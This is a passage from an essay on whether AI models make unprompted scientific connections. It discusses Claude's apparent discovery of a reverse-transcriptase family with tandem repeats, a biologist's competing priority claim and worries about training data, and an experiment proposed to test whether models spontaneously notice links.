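This is closer to unprompted noticing than the mathematical results, because the instruction didn't mention repeats. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues contrast it with the usual genome-search software, which can only find features someone has specified beforehand. They report that Claude identified the family by reading the DNA directly, and traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The agents' work also resembles part of Gwern's loop, since they examined many items and kept the few that seemed interesting. But people started the search and confined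 it to one type of enzyme.

Anthropic's scientists did the laboratory work and found that the row of repeats produces a series of separate short RNAs, but they don't know what the system does. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that other scientists had not yet reviewed the results. Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks that Anthropic released. A Stanford team had independently described a similar but distinct system.

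Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen challenged the claim. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that he said the finding matched work his team had been sharing with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNAs over a year before the announcement, using the same experimental data that Claude later located. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and fears that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

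If Anthropic is right about the training data, Claude found the system independently. Biologists would care whether Mestre found it first, but Claude's discovery would still be evidence that a model can notice such a pattern. If text from Mestre's drafts did reach the training data, Claude may have picked out this family because it had already learned that the family was interesting. Yoon and colleagues' analysis of the repeat signals doesn't rule this out, since a model with that hint would still have to find the repeats in the DNA. Outsiders can't inspect the training data to find out.

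### Reaching a connection and noticing one

Taken at face value, the proofs and the enzyme search answer the literal form of Patel's question, because models have now made connections that led to new results. But people had first given the models a problem or a dataset to work on, and the models used hours of computation. This shows that a model can work out a consequence of what it has learned or read, but not that it would have noticed the consequence while doing something else.

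The lack of well-known unprompted discoveries is weak evidence that models don't connect scattered knowledge. Most conversations with models are private, and a user who asked for a summary might ignore a speculative remark about another disease. Developers also train models to do what users ask, so a model could detect a connection and not mention it.

An experimenter could test this directly by giving a model a routine task, such as summarising a paper that contains half of a connection when the other half is in the model's training text, and recording whether the model mentions the connection. Nobody could have published the connection before the training text ended, or the model might simply recall it. For fish oil and Raynaud's, the test would need a capable model trained only on text from before Swanson's paper, which may be hard to build because there is so much less of that text. The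 experimenter would also have to count false connections, because a model that suggested a cure in every summary would sometimes be right by chance.
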